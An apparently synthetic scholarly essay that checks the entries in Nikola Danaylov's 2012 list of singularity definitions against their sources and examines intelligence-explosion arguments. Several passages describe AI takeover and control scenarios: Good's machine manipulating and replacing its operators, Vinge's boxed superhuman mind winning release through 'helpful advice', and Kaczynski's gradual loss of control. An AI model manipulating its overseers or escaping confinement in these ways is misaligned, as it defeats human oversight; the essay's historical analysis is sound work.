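# Nikola Danaylov's "17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity"

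## Danaylov, his blog and the word "singularity" before April 2012

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history that technology would cause, usually through machines more intelligent than people. Writers disagree about what the break would consist of, and on 18 April 2012 Nikola Danaylov, a blogger in Toronto, published a page collecting some of their definitions. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists sixteen in what he calls "a rough chronological order", beginning with an editor's 1847 remark about a calculating machine. The seventeenth entry invites readers to write their own. The page's last-modified date is 9 July 2024, so its present wording may differ in places from the original.

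A few terms come up throughout. A superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Strong AI is Danaylov's term for a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level (philosophers often use it for the claim that a computer running the right program really has a mind). In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better system, which then does the same. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid rise in intelligence that would follow once machines design better machines.

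### The blog, the podcast and a first definition

The About page of Singularity Weblog, Danaylov's site, describes him as Bulgarian by birth, with a first degree in political science, philosophy and economics from the University of Toronto and a master's in political science from York University, also in Toronto. His York thesis, *Hacking Destiny*, dealt with security where human and machine intelligence meet, and the biographical note to a later interview, *#131 Nikola Danaylov*, traces his interest in the singularity to those years. In 2011 he attended the graduate programme of Singularity University, a school at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. One of its founders was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularize the idea of the singularity.

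The blog dates from October 2009. In *Welcome to Singularity Blog*, Danaylov (2009) took the pen name "Socrates" and told readers that the site's value might lie less in its answers than in the questions it raised. "17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity" is consistent with that view, as it ends with a question to the reader.

The podcast followed eight months later. It had no real name at first, then became Singularity 1 on 1, and is now Singularity.FM. In *James Harvey* (2010), Danaylov introduced the first episode on 27 June and said he wanted interviews to "spark the discussion about the singularity". Three days later he posted a conversation with Michael Anissimov, media director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that organised workshops on the subject. In *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (2010), he admitted he had "a long way to go" as an interviewer.

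Anissimov is one of four people on the 2012 list whom Danaylov had already interviewed. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, came on the show on 3 November 2010 (*Kevin Kelly: Technology Doesn't Want A Singularity*, 2010). Danaylov interviewed the computer scientist James Martin, whose money founded the Oxford Martin School, on 10 February 2011 and posted the recording the next day (Danaylov, 2011, *James Martin*). The interview with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who introduced the term "technological singularity", bears most directly on the later list. On 16 April 2011, a year and two days before the list appeared, Danaylov reported that he had asked Vinge for his definition and for the story behind the term (Danaylov, 2011, *Vernor Vinge*). The four episode numbers in Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast* (2, 12, 18 and 22) match the order of these dates. Two others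 on the list, the futurist John Smart and Kurzweil, came on the show after the article, as episodes 57 and 73.

On 23 January 2010, before he had a podcast, Danaylov described the technological singularity in *Top 10 Singularitarians of All Time* as an "event or sequence thereof likely to occur at or after the birth of AI", and especially when AI surpasses human intelligence. The definition is mostly about when the singularity would occur, with very little about what it is. Even the timing is loose, because AI, in the ordinary sense of the term, was already more than fifty years old. At the end of the 2012 article, in brackets after a definition he prefers, Danaylov gives a more precise version that replaces "AI" with "strong artificial intelligence" and "after" with "shortly after".

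The 2010 post is also something like a first draft of the 2012 list. Danaylov counted as "singularitarians" everyone with a lasting influence on the singularity, including its enemies. Twelve of the sixteen people in the 2012 list already appear in the post. Kurzweil, Vinge, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, the mathematician Alan Turing and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", were among its ten main entries, and the other seven were honourable mentions at the end. Danaylov reused his paragraph on Butler almost word for word. He changed his source for Vinge's coining of the term from the novel *Marooned in Realtime* to the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. The interview with Vinge took place between the two posts and may have led to the correction.

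### What the word meant already

The 2012 article opens with five dictionary meanings of "singularity" that Danaylov took from Wiktionary. The everyday meaning is the state of being singular or unusual. The word can also mean a point where all parallel lines meet, as the rails of a straight track seem to do on the horizon, or a point where a measured variable becomes infinite or impossible to measure. In mathematics, it is a value at which a function has no derivative, meaning no definite slope. In physics, it is a place in spacetime where gravity makes matter infinitely dense, as in a black hole.

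The mathematical meaning of "singularity" covers more than infinite values. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because its values grow without limit as x shrinks towards 0, and it has no value at 0 itself. The function |x|, the distance of x from zero, also has a singularity at 0, though its values stay finite there. Its slope changes abruptly from −1 to +1, so it has no single slope at that point. Someone who applies the word to history could therefore mean a quantity that grows to infinity, or merely an abrupt change from one trend to another.

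Infinite density is likewise only a rough version of what physicists mean by a singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) treats a spacetime singularity as a failure in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic structure of it, and adds that attempts to make this precise run into numerous difficulties. Writers on technology mostly took from physics the idea that prediction fails. Wiktionary's entry for *singularity* quotes Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* (1988) as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict would break down at the singularity, but that an observer outside the black hole would be unaffected, because no light or other signal could reach them from it. The event horizon is the boundary that holds those signals in, and in the debate about technology it stands for the point beyond which people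 cannot predict or understand the future. The analogy is loose, because a black hole's horizon shields outside observers from the breakdown, while a technological singularity would happen to the people trying to see past it.

None of the five meanings that Danaylov copied is about technology. By May 2024 Wiktionary had a separate technological sense, a turning point at which human history as we have known it ends. In that definition, superhuman machine intelligence is the catalyst only "for some writers".

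### Fast growth and infinite growth

Exponential growth does not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2ᵗ after t years. After a century it is about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which is still finite, and there is no date at which it becomes infinite. The quantity 1/(10 − t), by contrast, grows without bound as t approaches 10.

| Years (t) | Doubling every year, 2ᵗ | 1/(10 − t) |
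|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 |
| 9.9 | about 955 | 10 |
| 9.99 | about 1,017 | 100 |
| 9.999 | about 1,023 | 1,000 |
| 9.9999 | about 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | no value |

The second quantity stays below the first until about eight and a half hours before the end of the tenth year, and then it grows past every finite number. At t = 10 the formula divides by zero. This is a finite-time singularity, where a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. An exponential curve never has one, because it always takes the same time to double, which is a year for the first quantity. The second quantity takes five years to grow from 0.1 to 0.2, two and a half to reach 0.4, then one and a quarter to double again. Since 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

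The AI researcher Toby Walsh later raised this difference as an objection. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) compared 1/(1 − t) with 2ᵗ and pointed out that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. He added that "exponential" depends on the scale, since the logarithm of the doubling quantity rises by the same amount every year. (Taking logarithms does not remove a true finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of 1/(10 − t) also grows without limit as t approaches 10.) Walsh calls these points quibbles, and that seems right. They show that the name is inexact for many of its uses, but they do not bear on whether machines will overtake people, which Walsh expected within 30 or 40 years.

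Some authors do mean infinity, though. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, published *Can Intelligence Explode?* two months before Danaylov's list. He describes the technological singularity as a scenario in which self-accelerating advances "cause infinite progress in finite time" (Hutter, 2012). He therefore distinguishes two terms that others use interchangeably. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase to far beyond the human level, while an intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time.

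An argument that would lead to the stronger result goes back to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computer designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) builds on this in *The Singularity*, supposing that each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor. After ten generations, the machine would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, with a day and a half left before the four-year mark. The infinitely many remaining generations would all have to fit into that time.

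Nobody in this debate needs to believe that the process could continue forever. Chalmers says that the known laws of physics rule this out, and Hutter thinks that they will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. Both add that the physical limits are so far above present computers or human brains that a process that reached them would still come close enough to a singularity to deserve the name. Hutter also reports the economist Robin Hanson's history of growth, in which nothing ever becomes infinite. The human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, and superhuman machines might cut the doubling time to a month or a week. Growth is exponential within each stage, and the abrupt change between stages, like the corner at zero in the graph of |x|, is what would justify calling this a singularity.

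The four-year calculation is weakest where it assumes that every round brings as large a gain as the one before. Walsh gives a counterexample in which each generation of an AI system improves by only half as much as the last one did. Such a system can improve for ever without exceeding double its original intelligence. The sum is of the same kind as before, but the gains halve instead of the waiting times. Whether real AI research resembles the first series or the second is an empirical question that a definition of the singularity can't settle.

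### Scholars and the singularity by early 2012

Chalmers wrote his paper partly because he thought academics had neglected the topic. Good was an eminent statistician, but few people appreciated his 1965 article at the time, and later discussion took place mostly in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers suspected that scholars had been put off because the idea seemed speculative.

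He also found the word in use for several different things. In a loose sense, as Chalmers sorts them, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense it refers to speed and intelligence going to infinity. He settled on a moderate "core" sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. (He credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar sorting of 2007, which Danaylov's list includes as an entry.)

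Chalmers builds his argument on this core sense. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that, provided that nothing such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one better than itself. Walsh replies that skill at a task differs from the ability to improve that skill, and that learning programs which got better at recognising speech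 had not improved their own learning method. He considers this one of the strongest arguments against a singularity.

Hutter agreed with almost everything in Chalmers's paper, but he thought it avoided the hardest question by not saying what intelligence is. Without an answer, it is unclear who would notice an explosion. If everything inside a society running on computers speeds up together, its members may feel no change, while people outside soon see only activity too fast and dense to follow, which might look like random noise. This account of the event horizon is more exact than most in the popular literature because it explains why outsiders could no longer see what was happening.

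Danaylov knew at least part of this work. In *Philosopher David Chalmers on the Singularity*, Danaylov (2010) referred readers to Chalmers's paper on 9 April 2010. In *Philosopher David Chalmers*, Danaylov (2012) presented an interview he had recorded with Chalmers on 9 March, less than six weeks before the list came out. Neither Chalmers nor Hutter has an entry on the list, but Hutter's short history of the idea begins where the list does, with the four-function mechanical calculator of the 1840s.

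## The entries from 1847 to 1995, checked against their sources

Of the people quoted in the first eight entries, only von Neumann, at second hand, and Vinge use the word "singularity", and only Vinge defines a technological singularity. The others anticipate parts of the idea or argue about something close to it. Where fuller texts are available, Danaylov's quotations are mostly accurate, but several leave out important words, most seriously the quotation from Good.

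### Thornton, Butler and Turing

The first entry dates from 1847, when R. Thornton, who edited a religious periodical in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wrote about a new calculator that could add, subtract, multiply and divide. Hutter gives the reference as "The Age of Machinery", on page 281 of the fourth volume of *The Expounder of Primitive Christianity*. Danaylov calls the periodical the *Primitive Expounder*. Thornton mainly worries that pupils who get their answers by turning a crank will stop doing the mental work. As an afterthought, he wonders whether better machines might find a way to "remedy all their own defects" and go on to produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind".

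Thornton's sentence combines self-improvement and incomprehensible results, the two ideas that Good and Vinge later developed. But Thornton gives no reason to expect either, and the remark may well be sarcastic. The wording is also uncertain, because the extract starts mid-sentence and "its introduction" does not agree with "such machines", so a copyist may have dropped something. The original page does not seem to be online. A January 2013 copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* has the same extract, including the opening ellipsis. That copy was made nine months after Danaylov's list, so it is evidence that the extract was in circulation, but not of where he found it.

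In Danaylov's summary of "Darwin among the Machines", which Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, machines keep evolving until they replace people. Danaylov also quotes Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He leaves out the article's proposed remedy, "war to the death" against every machine, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline published eighteen days before Danaylov's list. In the novel, the Erewhonians have already fought that war, after a treatise by one of their scholars persuaded them to destroy their machines. Danaylov's quotation comes from this treatise, so "Butler argued that" is too simple for a satire that gives the argument to a fictional author.

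The scholar argues that machines' lack of consciousness today does not guarantee that they will lack it in the future. A mollusc has little consciousness either, and machines are advancing much faster than animals or plants. The argument is about rates of change and does not involve a sudden break. In his 1863 article, Butler expects people to find themselves the inferior race only "in the course of ages".

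*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, credits Butler with first raising the possibility that machines might reproduce and evolve by natural selection. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a device with sensors and circuitry that would learn by association. George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" took up Butler's themes in a dialogue and added mass unemployment. Danaylov's list goes straight from Butler to Alan Turing, almost eighty years later.

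Turing's entry comes from "Intelligent Machinery: A Heretical Theory", which Danaylov calls a paper, though Turing wrote it as a talk. Danaylov quotes Turing as saying without qualification that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", but Muehlhauser's extract starts four words earlier, with "it seems probable that". Danaylov's ellipsis then omits the sentence in which Turing gives his reasons, that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. The next sentence, which says people must "therefore" expect machines to take control, depends on those reasons. The passage does not discuss machines that design better machines. Turing names *Erewhon* as his model for the takeover.

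In a second warning from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing supposed, at least for the sake of argument, that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that even then the species would feel "greatly humbled". Good and Kaczynski both came to doubt that turning off the power would work.

### Von Neumann at second hand

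John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, died in 1957. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described one of their conversations in a tribute published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* in May 1958. Danaylov writes that von Neumann "said" the words he quotes, but they are Ulam's summary of what the conversation centred on. Vinge's 1993 essay, which survives online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), quotes the whole sentence, including the words "and changes in the mode of human life", which Danaylov replaces with dots. In the full sentence, both technological progress and these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

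"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, has one at z = 0. In any region around zero, however small, the function takes every value except 0, whereas 1/x only grows in magnitude as x approaches zero. An essential singularity would be a good image for unpredictability, but we can't tell from Ulam's sentence whether von Neumann meant the term technically.

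The sentence doesn't mention machine intelligence. Vinge noticed this and thought von Neumann meant "normal progress", whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Von Neumann did come close to Good's idea in lectures of 1949, which Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that automata, or self-operating machines, can only build machines simpler than themselves until they reach a critical level of complexity, above which the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. These lectures would have been a stronger reason to put von Neumann on the list, but Danaylov doesn't mention them.

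Danaylov instead adds a second quotation, which defines the singularity as the moment after which technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". He calls this definition "alleged" and gives no source. The words aren't in Ulam's sentence, which doesn't mention incomprehensibility, and their origin remains untraced, so they are poor evidence of what von Neumann thought. In 2001, Vinge similarly remembered von Neumann as saying that progress would make the situation "unknowable". The second quotation may have started as a loose paraphrase of that kind.

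### Good's argument and its missing condition

I. J. Good worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. The passage on Danaylov's list comes from Good's long paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which is mostly about brains. In the introduction, Good set out to remove some of the "magic" from the brain with a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He wrote that such machines would design all later ones, but declined to guess what design principles they would use.

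The argument itself takes only three sentences. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than the ones people design, including itself, and the new machine can do the same again.
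5. This produces an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and people need never invent anything else.

The definition supports the argument only as far as step 3. Step 4 also assumes that people built the first machine using a skill at which it now exceeds them. If they succeeded by luck, or by a method nobody understood, the machine's design skill might not be enough to repeat their success. Good also compares the machine with any one person, though thousands of people might have helped build it. He could reply that the machine can be copied thousands of times. And, as Walsh objected, a series of improvements is an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too fast. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong.

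Good had been working on the idea for some years. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat traces it to 1960, when IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network, and to talks Good gave two years later. These dates are slightly late. Muehlhauser quotes a text from 1959 in which Good already describes a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion". Good writes that the outcome will be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing is to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

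Another early version, which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy quotes, adds an argument about cost. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby for many times the money, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

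Danaylov ends his quotation from Good's 1965 paper with a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", but Good's sentence continues. Vinge and Barrat both quote the rest, which makes the claim conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The condition restricts the promise in step 5. It doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, since steps 1 to 4 work equally well for a hostile machine. Under the condition, people can stop inventing and leave the rest to machines only if they control the machine, and Good expected them to learn how from the machine itself. That plan is precarious because advice on control is least trustworthy when it comes from a machine that nobody yet controls. Without the condition, Good seems to say that people could stop inventing regardless. A reader who knows Good only from Danaylov's list would not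 learn that he raised the problem of control in the same sentence as the last invention.

The cut was common, and there is no sign that Danaylov made it himself. Wikipedia's 2013 text stops at the same word, as does MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, even though MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) exists largely because of the worry that the missing words express. But Danaylov could have found the full sentence in the Vinge essay that he quotes in his next entry.

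Barrat points out that people also usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Good was therefore recommending the machine while admitting that nobody knew how to control it. By 1970 he no longer trusted the off switch. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good imagines the machine recommending its own operators, ensuring that they are well paid, and later replacing them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation". In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

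### Vinge in 1983 and 1993

As Danaylov says, Good never used the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge did, in a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a science magazine. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Much of the passage is about fiction. Vinge wrote that writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war along the way to keep its world intelligible. Danaylov omits the words "and progress enough", which the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, an online reference work, includes in its quotation, but the omission hardly changes the sense.

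Danaylov says that Vinge's 1983 *Omni* piece introduced the term "technological singularity". He repeated the claim less than four weeks later in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Socrates, 2012), with a scan of the page. But the passage he quotes uses "singularity" without "technological". In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) date Vinge's first use of the full phrase to 1988, though they accept that he had referred to the concept in 1983. But in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the dictionary quotes, Vinge said that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His website's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls the *Omni* piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He probably said the phrase in 1982 and published the idea in 1983. The 1988 date could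 be right only for the exact phrase in print, and Lara and colleagues quote nothing to support it.

The 1993 essay is a much fuller statement. Vinge presented it that March at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Danaylov joins its abstract's forecast of superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" to later sentences that call the event a singularity. Danaylov's wording differs slightly from the online copy, probably because more than one version circulated. He leaves out the reasoning between the two passages, where Vinge argues that greater intelligence will speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence, each time more quickly. Vinge compares this to evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can test a plan in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests even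 faster would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the animals.

Danaylov includes Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network could do so together with its users. The link between person and computer could become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human brain. Only the first route involves machines alone, and Vinge thought that extending people's own minds, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than AI. He had hoped that it would also be clearly safer, but decided that amplified individuals might form a "sinister elite" with competitive instincts developed over millions of years.

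The list leaves out the date range in Vinge's essay, which is the easiest part to check. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". The thirty-year period in the essay's abstract ended in March 2023, but 2030 is still ahead.

The range depends heavily on hardware. At a workshop in 1992, Vinge reports, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in about fifteen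 years and the larger in about fifty, well after 2030. Vinge thought that in the pessimistic case computing power would level off before the gap closed, because people would fail to automate the design work, and there might never be a singularity. In 2010 he kept his dates, but his talk notes, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), replace the biological route with "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors.

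Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and he argued that locking it up would fail. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner, enough time to devise "helpful advice" that led to release. The prisoner has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-level mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, because speed alone might never give a dog's mind a human insight.

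This entry is the first real definition on the list, but it gives the "essence" of the Singularity as superhuman intelligence in one place and as the "intellectual runaway" in another. These differ unless Good's step 4 holds, because a single superhuman mind that could not improve on itself would satisfy only the first. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, Vinge also said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point. Yet the 1993 essay contains several guesses about life after the Singularity, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

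### Moravec and Kaczynski

Some of the evidence for Vinge's dates came from *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, which Vinge cites for the steady growth of computing power. In Danaylov's summary, the book predicts that a new series of artificial species will emerge starting around 2030 or 2040 and eventually succeed humanity. Wikipedia had nearly the same sentence in January 2013, and again it is unclear from the dates who borrowed from whom.

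The quotation comes from a 1993 paper. "The Age of Robots" compares factory machines without computers to single cells, and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. A thousandfold increase in computing power within the decade should produce robots comparable to reptiles, with the equivalents of mammals, primates and human reasoning following over the next half-century. The thousandfold increase is optimistic, since it requires computing power to double every year for ten years. At eighteen months per doubling, it would take fifteen years. The analogy also assumes that greater computing power brings new abilities, in the order they evolved.

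Moravec's passage describes a succession of stages, none of which is a break. Change speeds up once machines no longer depend on human learning, and it continues until matter itself has become "fine-grained purposeful thought". He leaves the reader to decide whether humanity will then have produced an heir or transformed itself. Danaylov does not give Moravec's reason for going ahead with intelligent machines, which Muehlhauser quotes from the 1988 book. Moravec accepted that these machines threaten human existence, but he thought that a culture that stopped growing would sooner or later succumb to a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster.

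Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, drew the opposite conclusion in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto that *The Washington Post* printed in 1995. In the passage on the list, he supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and considers one case, in which the machines make their own decisions. He expected that people would then hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions gave better results, without any revolt by the machines or deliberate surrender to them. In time, the decisions needed to run society would become too complex for people to make. The machines would then be in "effective control", and turning them off would "amount to suicide".

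Unlike Turing's and Good's takeovers, Kaczynski's scenario needs no contest between people and machines. People could still switch the machines off, but they would depend on them too much to do it. The scenario doesn't strictly need superhuman machines or an explosion either, because people could come to depend on machines that are merely better at the decisions delegated to them. The argument is weakest where it treats the drift as irreversible. A society could pay to keep some people in practice, as airlines do with pilots who mostly supervise an autopilot, though competition would discourage the expense. Kaczynski describes a loss of control that could happen gradually and unnoticed, so his passage is an odd choice for a list of definitions of a singularity.

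## The entries from 1997 to 2012, the ordering and Danaylov's conclusion

The ninth entry is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). Danaylov dates the entry to 1997, when Bostrom wrote the paper. Like Kaczynski's entry, it is not about a singularity as such.

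The definition specifies little beyond a level of ability, so a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it need not be conscious. Danaylov's quotation stops just before Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. Such groups can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and a person is better than they are at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. One of Vinge's four routes was a large computer network that wakes up together with its users, and Bostrom's definition would cover it only if the whole became a single intellect.

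Danaylov writes that Bostrom "seems to embrace" Good's intelligence explosion. The quoted definition doesn't support this, because a superintelligence that never improved itself would still meet it. The remark may fit the paper as a whole better, because the paper also considers how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI.

Much of the paper is about hardware. Bostrom multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. Moravec's estimate, based on the human retina, was only 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure and seventeen short of Bostrom's. At twelve to eighteen months per doubling, computers would match the brain's raw power between 2004 and 2024. Bostrom thought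 there was a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

### Kurzweil's definition and Kelly's summary of it

The tenth entry comes from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and Danaylov's quotation matches the opening chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). Kurzweil defines the Singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Danaylov remarks that this is "not entirely consistent" with Vinge's definition, but does not say why. The main difference is that Vinge's singularity depends on superhuman intelligence, which Kurzweil's definition does not mention. Vinge also expected the world to pass beyond human understanding, while Kurzweil expected people to keep up by merging with their machines, so that only "unenhanced" people would see a rupture.

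Kurzweil estimated that the rate of major innovation doubles every decade. A century contains ten doublings, so the 21st century would bring about 1,024 times as much progress as the 20th, which he rounds to a thousand. He accepts that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity" and that growth rates stay finite.

For the eleventh entry, Danaylov quotes Kevin Kelly without a source. Kelly wrote the sentence under the initials KK in *The Singularity is Near*, a short review of Kurzweil's book dated 18 January 2006. In the original, the change of the last "millions years" gives way to the change of the next five minutes, while Danaylov's version has "million years".

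Taken literally, the sentence describes much faster change than Kurzweil predicted. When a rate of change doubles at regular intervals, each interval brings as much change as all of the past. (In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, the terms add up to 15, and the next is 16.) With Kurzweil's doubling time, the next ten years would match the last million years. For the next five minutes to bring that much change, the rate of progress would have to double every five minutes.

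The sentence also isn't Kelly's own view. He was summing up Kurzweil's idea, which he had rejected by May 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website, The Technium. An exponential curve on ordinary axes seems to turn vertical near its right-hand end, wherever that end is. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly called the singularity "meaningless" for this reason. He also questioned whether people are clever enough to set off an intelligence explosion. A chimp is much more intelligent than an ant, yet it cannot build a mind smarter than itself, and people may have the same limitation. Danaylov must have known that Kelly was a sceptic, since he had titled their 2010 interview "Technology Doesn't Want A Singularity".

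Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that the consequences of a doubling depend on the level already reached. When the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. The later doubling from 10 million to 20 million had the same shape on a graph but far greater effects. This answers the Franklin example if there is a fixed level at which growth becomes transformative, such as the computing power of the brain, but the definition on Danaylov's list doesn't include such a level.

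Kurzweil added that the word refers to a black hole's event horizon and not to infinity, which is odd, because his book introduces it with a graph of 1/x. He took the horizon image from Vinge but, unlike Vinge, thought that people could work out a good deal about life beyond it.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry is a way of sorting the others. In an essay that MIRI (2007) posted on its blog on 30 September, he divided thinking about the singularity into three schools. Each school has a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

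According to the accelerating change school, people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little because advances in technology speed up further advances. The school's bolder claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, the futurist Alvin Toffler as advocates.

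The event horizon school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so technology that improves on human intelligence will make the future different in kind. Its bolder claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and predicting any superhuman mind would likewise require matching its intelligence. Yudkowsky names Vinge as the school's advocate and considers this the original meaning of "Singularity".

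The core claim of the intelligence explosion school, which Yudkowsky assigns to Good and himself, is that intelligence creates technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The loop does not require AI, because people with computer links in their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design better links. The bolder claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, one initial improvement would lead to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the process would die out. If the average stayed above 1, only physics would limit the total.

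Yudkowsky holds that the core claims of the three schools support one another while the bolder claims tend to conflict. Danaylov omits this distinction when he reports that many of the definitions are "mutually incompatible rather than mutually supporting", although someone could accept the core claims of all three schools without contradiction.

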